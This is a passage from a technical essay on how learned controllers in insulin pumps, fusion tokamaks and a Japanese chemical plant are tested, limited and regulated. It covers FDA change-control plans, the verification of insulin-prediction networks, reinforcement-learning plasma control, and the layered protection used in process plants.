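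The FDA requires safe therapy after a lost connection but doesn't specify a default response. Stopping the pump is safe only for a while, because a person without basal insulin can develop ketoacidosis. Omnipod 5 is a commercial system with a conventional algorithm. According to Innolitics, which reproduces FDA clearance papers, it gives no more than the preprogrammed basal dose after 20 minutes without sensor data and resumes full automation when a valid reading arrives. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version of this algorithm that runs on the pump itself. The wearer can also switch to manual mode.

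MobiHealthNews quotes the FDA's warning that "incorrect and inappropriate calculation" can still occur in a system the agency has assessed for reliability and cleared.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A maker that retrains a network would often need a new FDA submission before releasing the updated version. A predetermined change control plan removes that need for updates the maker can describe in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application.

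For an insulin network, a plan might allow retraining on data from more users while keeping the same inputs and dose limits. It could require every new version to cause no more low glucose than the old one in a fixed set of simulated and recorded cases. A version that failed would not be released. Adding heart rate as an input would fall outside the plan and probably require a new submission.

The guidance has been final since August 2025 and covers all three main routes to market. It also explains which changes still require a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA is therefore more flexible than the aviation regulators, though the maker has to do the same testing for each release.

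Such plans suit networks that do not change between releases. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia diabetes centre, hopes the network will also learn from the person wearing the pump. Each pump could then have a different controller, though a fixed dose limit would still apply to all.

### When more insulin raised the predicted glucose

Kushner and colleagues studied glucose-predicting neural networks that a model predictive controller could use to choose insulin doses. Each network received seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the previous 30 minutes and predicted glucose an hour later. The researchers checked whether the networks met a requirement of basic physiology, that more insulin must not raise the predicted glucose when everything else is equal.

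The check compares two copies of the network:

1. Give both copies the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy.
2. Limit the inputs to plausible values, such as glucose between 40 and 400 mg/dL that changes by at most 25 in five minutes.
3. Have a solver find the largest amount by which the second prediction can exceed the first. If that amount is zero or less, the property holds for that dose.
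4. Repeat for each of the seven doses.

Two of the three networks failed. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. In one counterexample, a real patient's glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL over half an hour. Increasing a single insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the network's prediction from 181.4 to 207.7 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this network might respond to dangerously low glucose by giving more insulin.

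The likely cause is in the training data. People take large doses just before meals, and the meal then raises their glucose. If the data include the dose but not the meal, training can link the rise to the insulin. Kushner and colleagues had already excluded periods with a recorded meal between the inputs and the predicted value, so unrecorded or slightly earlier meals may be responsible. The violations were larger at normal and low glucose than at high glucose. Only 6% of the training readings were in the low range, where a mistake does the most harm.

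Accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. The two faulty networks had typical errors of 46 and 47 mg/dL, compared with 46 for the sound one and 56 for simply predicting no change. The solver found almost the same worst cases when it used only 10,800 real glucose histories, so the fault also occurs on realistic inputs.

The third network satisfies the property by design. Insulin enters its first layer only through weights that are zero or negative, and all later weights are zero or positive. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so extra insulin can only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. These constraints barely reduce accuracy. A solver could repeat the check after every retraining, so it would be a good test for a change control plan.

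The property is still weak. A network that ignored insulin completely would satisfy it, and so would one that got the direction of insulin's effect right but the size wrong by a factor of three.

### Model patients and real ones

A proof about the closed loop also needs equations for the patient. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) used a standard model of glucose and insulin to study a simple controller that switches between preset basal rates. Kushner and colleagues explain that such models often fit individuals badly because many parameters differ from person to person and some variables are almost impossible to measure. Measuring insulin in blood plasma directly, for example, requires radioactive tracers. A person's sensitivity to insulin also changes over time.

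The FDA accepts a simulator built on such a model in place of animal trials, which is sensible for early screening. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) used a version of it to find which meal times and sizes would keep a simulated adolescent's glucose below a limit, with 95% confidence.

Other drugs raise the same difficulty. *Vancomycert* (Sirman et al., 2026) studies dosing of the antibiotic vancomycin, which patients absorb and clear at different rates depending on kidney function, weight and age. It argues that network solvers can't handle nonlinear dynamics, unlimited time or variation between patients, so it combines a solver with a theorem prover. This overstates the limits of current solvers, since α,β-CROWN accepts nonlinear formulas. But variation between patients is a real obstacle, because a proof for a range of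 patients helps only those whose bodies stay within that range.

Dose limits and rules for suspending insulin protect against a faulty network without any proof about it, like the monitors on the F-16, but a suspension rule can act too late because insulin works slowly. Suppose one unit an hour keeps a person's glucose steady, and each extra unit eventually lowers it by 50 mg/dL. A faulty network commands three units an hour, the most the pump can deliver. If glucose starts at 150 mg/dL and insulin takes an hour to act, the sensor shows nothing unusual during that hour. By the end of the hour, the body has two extra units, enough to bring glucose down to 50, so stopping the pump at a reading of 70 is too late. Each hour of suspension eventually recovers 50 mg/dL, but that effect is also delayed.

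A better rule counts the insulin already delivered. To keep glucose from falling below 70 mg/dL, it must stop the pump after 1.6 extra units, which take 48 minutes to deliver at the hourly limit. Without that limit, one bad command could deliver a dangerous dose at once. The right cutoff also depends on the person's sensitivity to insulin. If exercise raises it to 80 mg/dL per unit, the same 1.6 units bring glucose down to 22 mg/dL, and the pump should have stopped after 30 minutes.

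The FDA's *Product Classification* already has a category for simple insulin suspension, in which a controller stops and restarts insulin at specified thresholds. Its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) clears a Medtronic algorithm that responds to predicted low glucose, so it should act earlier than one that uses a fixed threshold.

### What the wearer needs to know

The pump can't raise glucose, so the last fallback is for a person to supply sugar, and that person has to know what has failed. The actions in the table are ordinary diabetes practice.

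| Failure | What the controller does | Danger | What the wearer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the sensor makes it read low | Reduces or stops insulin | Glucose rises; a false alarm may prompt unneeded sugar | Move off the sensor and check with a finger-prick test |
| Sensor readings stop | Omnipod 5 gives at most the preset basal dose | The system can't react to falling glucose | Test by hand until readings return |
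| The pump line blocks | Keeps commanding insulin that doesn't arrive | High glucose, then ketoacidosis | Replace the line, test for ketones and follow the plan for injecting by hand |
| Exercise raises insulin sensitivity | May give too much insulin | Low glucose | Use an activity setting in advance and carry sugar |

A compressed sensor usually does limited harm. For the person in the example, half an hour without insulin eventually raises glucose by about 25 mg/dL. But such errors can be hard to recognise in the data. In the counterexample from a real patient, the readings fell from 72 to 43 mg/dL in the last five minutes, faster than Kushner and colleagues considered plausible. Pressure on the sensor could have caused that, but so could another sensor error or an unusually fast fall in glucose.

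A blocked line is worse because the controller's record of insulin is wrong even though the sensor is accurate. The controller may count the missing doses as active. Once the insulin already in the body wears off, the same person's glucose rises by about 50 mg/dL an hour, from 120 to 270 in three hours. If the wearer then injects insulin without entering it, the controller may give more on top. A warning therefore needs to tell the wearer that the insulin may not have arrived, as well as that glucose is high. The FDA requires the controller to log blockages that the pump reports, but that log would omit any blockage the pump hasn't detected.

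Exercise is the only cause of failure in the table with a published rate for the network, at about one episode of low glucose in every five supervised sessions. In all 16 cases the participant had to stop and take glucose, although none fell below 54 mg/dL. According to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), Rayhan Lal of Stanford University called exercise the greatest remaining challenge for full automation, partly because motion sensors measure its intensity poorly. In its labelling rule, the FDA asks for rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, which help a patient and doctor choose a device. Knowing how often each cause leads to these events would also help the wearer use the device safely.

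## A fusion experiment and a chemical plant: what operators ask for

The operators of a fusion experiment in Switzerland and a chemical plant in Japan decided for themselves whether to hand control to a learned policy, whereas insulin pumps need the FDA's clearance. The operators wanted tests, limits on what the policy could do, and a way to take control back, and neither group relied on a proof that the policy was safe.

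### Ten thousand decisions a second

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma away from its walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, has magnetic coils that can give the plasma many shapes. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better, but they are unstable because any drift up or down tends to grow. If control fails, the plasma can disrupt, meaning it suddenly collapses and releases its energy into the machine.

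Engineers usually control a plasma with several feedback loops and coil currents calculated in advance, and they have to redo much of this work for each new plasma shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes using a single network instead. Every tenth of a millisecond, the network receives 92 magnetic and current measurements, along with the desired shape, and sets the voltages of 19 coils. In the most unstable plasma tested, a small vertical displacement would double in about half a millisecond, or five control steps.

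They trained the policy in a simulator:

1. Each run starts from a plasma state taken from an earlier experiment. The simulator picks random values for properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, and the policy does not receive them.
2. The policy sets the coil voltages. The simulator adds delays, noise and voltage offsets like those of the real machine.
3. A reward measures how close the plasma's current, position and shape are to their targets.
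4. A larger network, the critic, learns to predict future reward, and the training program uses its predictions to adjust the policy.

With 5,000 simulators running in parallel, training usually took one to three days. Only the smaller network, with about 266,000 parameters, runs on TCV.

A policy trained this way can learn to rely on states that the simulator gets wrong. Degrave and colleagues knew roughly where those states were, so they stopped the simulation whenever the plasma reached one and gave the policy a large negative reward. They did the same for operating limits, such as the maximum coil current. TCV's power supplies can also stick at zero current if the current changes direction while the requested voltage is too low, so the team penalized currents near zero during training. The resulting policy raised the voltage when it reversed a current.

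These penalties discourage bad states but do not forbid them. Suppose breaking a limit carries a 100-point penalty, and operating close to it gains 2 extra points but breaks it in 1% of runs. The expected penalty is only 1 point, so training favours the riskier policy.

The policies worked on TCV without further training. In the main demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

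The only guarantee was on computing time. The team compiled each network into code that was certain to finish within 50 microseconds, and checked the timing before every deployment. Degrave and colleagues write that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". They recommend an interlock or a simpler fallback controller for any machine that can't tolerate disruptions. That includes ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France, which even a few disruptions could permanently damage.

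### Better in the simulator, worse on the machine

Some quantities settled slightly off target because the policy responds only to the latest measurements, not to past errors. The small system from the first section does the same if something pushes it by 0.1 at every step. With u = −x, it follows x_next = 0.2x + 0.1 and settles at 0.125 instead of 0.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, gave the policy the average of its past errors in plasma current as an extra input, which greatly reduced the steady error in simulation. In the small system, subtracting the average error from the action as well would bring the state down to about 0.056. A conventional controller adds up past errors instead of averaging them, so its correction keeps growing until the error is gone.

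They also tried a stricter reward for matching the plasma's shape.

| Controller | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training software | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, which would fit the way the error started low and grew during the run. But each TCV figure comes from a single run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

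A stricter reward also had mixed results in a harder task, the "snowflake", which brings two special points in the magnetic field close together to spread out the plasma's exhaust. On TCV, the error in the position of those points fell from 3.7 cm to 1.7 cm, though the 1.7 cm covers only the period before the policy lost control. The plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over.

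In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on this work, Tracey (2023) contrasted a "black-box agent" with conventional controllers, whose settings are usually clearly related to their performance. After a bad run, an engineer can often adjust one setting of a conventional controller, whereas the TCV researchers had a hypothesis and could retrain the agent.

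An operator can still measure how far outside its training conditions a policy works. On DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues tested a shape controller trained on a low-pressure plasma with 0.9 megawatts of heating (*Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*). At low pressure, it kept the plasma's shape and position within 2 cm of their targets. With up to 7.5 megawatts of heating and much higher pressure, the errors grew to 3 cm in shape and 8 cm in the position of the plasma's centre, close to the point where training runs had stopped. Operators could use these results to set a pressure limit, even though nobody has proved anything about the network.

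### The most cautious setting failed

Another policy on DIII-D tries to prevent tearing instabilities, in which the plasma's magnetic surfaces break. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it with a model that estimates the likelihood of tearing, T, 25 milliseconds ahead. The policy sets the heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward is

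- the normalised plasma pressure, if T is below a threshold k;
- k − T, which is zero or negative, otherwise.

A lower threshold k should make the policy more cautious. Seo and colleagues did one run each at k values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The plasma lasted until the planned end at 0.5 and 0.7, but at 0.2 a large instability appeared after 5.5 seconds.

The model had predicted that instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy commanded less heating. But the heating power was already at a minimum that engineers had set to keep the plasma from falling into a state that holds its energy less well. The training simulator did not include this minimum. The cautious policy often commanded low power, so it reached the minimum more often than the other policies did.

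A preset limit and a low threshold are both reasonable precautions, but here they conflicted. A similar conflict could arise whenever engineers add a safety limit to a trained policy, so they should put every such limit into the simulator before training. Three runs are too few to show that 0.5 is the best threshold. The threshold applies to a model's estimate at each moment, so a threshold of 0.2 does not mean that a run has a 20% chance of failing.

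### Shutting down a plasma with "high probability"

Switching off a plasma is risky because reducing its current often pushes it towards several limits at once. At JET, a European tokamak, raising the plasma current by about 15% increased the share of runs that disrupted from about 20% to 50%, and most of the disruptions happened during shutdown.

In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to plan safer tokamak shutdowns. Each tokamak run is expensive, according to MIT's account of the work, so they had little data. They trained a model, part physics and part neural network, on 311 shutdowns, only five of them from the high-performance conditions they cared about. The model can simulate about 10,000 shutdowns a second.

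Because the policy's only input is time, its output is a fixed plan for the current, shape and heating. The researchers programmed this plan into TCV's ordinary control system. People can inspect the plan before the run, but it can't respond to surprises.

To make the plan robust, the researchers simulated it many times with random starting conditions, heating, losses and control errors. Breaking a limit reduced the reward only if the estimated probability of breaking it exceeded 5%. This is a sensible way to avoid very slow, timid plans, but it is much weaker than a proof:

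- A proof covers every case in a stated set, whereas this rule tolerates violations in one simulated case out of 20.
- The 5% appears to apply to each limit separately. With four limited quantities, up to 20% of the simulated cases could break some limit at a given moment without any penalty.
- The probability depends on the random distributions. The researchers took some of them from data and chose others by judgement.
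- The limits themselves are only correlated with disruptions.

The experiments show how much the distributions matter.

| TCV run | What happened | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81635 | Reached the target current and energy, then disrupted; followed the planned shape poorly | A fault in old control software | Fixed after two more runs |
| 81751 | Lost vertical stability and disrupted | A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the instability grow about ten times as fast | Added gap errors to the simulator |
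| 82877 | Lost heating power and developed an unexpected instability, but shut down successfully | Neither event was in the simulator | Left for future work |

Before run 81751, the simulator never produced a gap error, so running more simulations would not have revealed the danger. A later plan, trained with gap errors, remained stable when similar errors occurred on TCV.

The last four runs all shut down successfully, two of them at a plasma current 20% higher than in the earlier experiments. The original plan had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes, while these runs got below the target of 40. This is a clear improvement, but with only four runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues note that the plans were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. If so, the simulator mattered more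 than the learning, and an operator could get much of the benefit without a learned policy.

### Two valves at a chemical plant

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, and the plant tries to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Conventional controllers couldn't balance these aims when the weather changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

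The chemical company JSR and Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, started a project in 2020 to give this job to a learned controller. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then compared its decisions with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and with live data. They also checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions.

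Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, adds that engineers sent the policy back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear. For six months, operators reviewed each valve setting the policy recommended and typed in those they accepted. This is better evidence than the shadow operation described in the European section because the accepted settings actually changed the plant's state, but it doesn't show what the rejected settings would have done.

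The policy controlled the valves directly only after that. It had to stay within rule-based limits, all existing alarms and automatic shutdowns remained active, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Operators could stop it at any time and return to normal control.

The policy ran for 35 days in January and February 2022 without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. It stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown and through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, and the plant formally adopted it in March 2023. By then JSR had sold the business, which is now ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% reduction in steam use, but according to a footnote this covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the reduction for the whole column may be smaller.

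Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened after the maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use even though the plant had changed, and presents this as evidence of robustness. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later Yokogawa customer story, says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the later account is right, there is much less support for the robustness claim.

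The operators were nervous at first. During the 35 days, some phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Their managers were more relaxed, since the plant had separate safety equipment and the staff could always go back to normal control. But going back means adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. The companies wanted automation partly because experienced workers were retiring, and people who never practise this task will get worse at it. Regular manual operation would keep the fallback usable, though it would use more steam.

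ENEOS says that by 2026 the policy had run for more than four years without problems attributed to the model. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in its main plant control system from 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says the learned controller runs inside the same station as the conventional control loops. If so, a hardware fault in the station could disable both the AI and its fallback, so the plant would need a shutdown system that doesn't depend on either.

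### Why the plant didn't need a proof

Process plants already have such a system. Under IEC 61511, the international safety standard for the process industry, engineers assume that ordinary control will sometimes fail, so they add independent layers of protection. The main one is usually a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. If the liquid rises too high, for example, this system can cut off the feed whatever the controller commands. It resembles the fighter aircraft's safety monitor, except that it usually stops the process rather than taking control of it.

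An ENEOS manager said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Control Global's coverage. The usual industrial practice is stricter, because engineers give the controller no credit in the safety calculation for preventing an accident that its own failure could start. The calculation is therefore the same for a learned policy and a conventional controller, and the plant needs no proof about either.

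The calculation does assume a failure rate for the control system. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for a control system that wasn't built to the safety standard. Many conventional systems have long records that support such a figure. A learned controller would need to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Four years without one would rule out only rates above one every 16 months. Combining records from many plants would shorten the time needed, if the plants and policies were similar enough.

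### What a shutdown layer leaves open

A learned controller that fails more often than expected makes accidents more likely, even if the shutdown system is unchanged. If control fails dangerously once every ten years and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100, an accident happens once every 1,000 years on average.

If a learned controller triggers the shutdown system once a month, an accident happens about every 55 years, 18 times as often as before. A shutdown system that misses one demand in 100 under annual testing breaks down about once in 50 years and is repaired after each breakdown, so accidents can't be more frequent than that. But with monthly demands, a broken system will usually face one before its next test, so most breakdowns lead to an accident. Multiplying the demand rate by the one-in-100 chance of a miss gives an accident every eight years, which is too pessimistic.

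The shutdown layer also does nothing about harms that aren't safety hazards:

- **Lost production.** If each shutdown costs two days, one a month costs 24 days a year. Restarting the plant brings risks of its own.
- **Equipment wear.** An operator who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes moves it 96 times a day. A policy that adjusts it every minute moves it 1,440 times. A valve good for a million movements would last more than 28 years in the first case and less than two in the second.
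- **Poor product.** A column can stay well within its safety limits while producing butadiene that nobody can sell.

An operator therefore has good reasons to ask for a failure record even when the safety case doesn't need one. The most useful figures would be monthly counts of automatic shutdowns, manual takeovers and valve movements, compared with the period before the policy. The companies report no takeovers in the first 35 days, but they don't report how many automatic shutdowns have happened since then.

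### When a learned component carries the safety function

None of this works if the learned component provides the protection itself, for example a camera network that stops a robot when a person comes near. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts such cases by what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that decides when to shut down the column |
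| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network that checks the safety sensors for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps engineers write its software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A column controller whose mistakes trigger extra shutdowns |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program that forecasts energy prices |

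On this reading, the Yokkaichi policy belongs at level C. Operators who call their controller "not safety-related" may be thinking of level D, in which case they would overlook the effect of extra demands.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I technology. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to achieve them. For Class III, they can't find adequate methods. A two-neuron controller could plausibly be in Class I, since engineers can check it completely, while a large camera network would be in Class II at best. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include requirements, guidance and worked examples.

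The EU Machinery Regulation, which is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It requires the same for such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves, but they can't do so for these components and systems, even if they follow a harmonised standard.

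The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If the software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. None of these requirements calls for a mathematical proof.

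It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that is frozen after training. Its behaviour was produced by training, and freezing it doesn't make that behaviour easier to check. But a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves and so needs no outside assessment. That narrow reading would exempt most of the learned controllers that companies want to sell.

A policy like the one in Yokkaichi would probably avoid this assessment under either reading, because a separate system performs the safety function. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to keep learned components out of safety functions, which is mostly good for safety as long as someone counts how often the separate system has to act.
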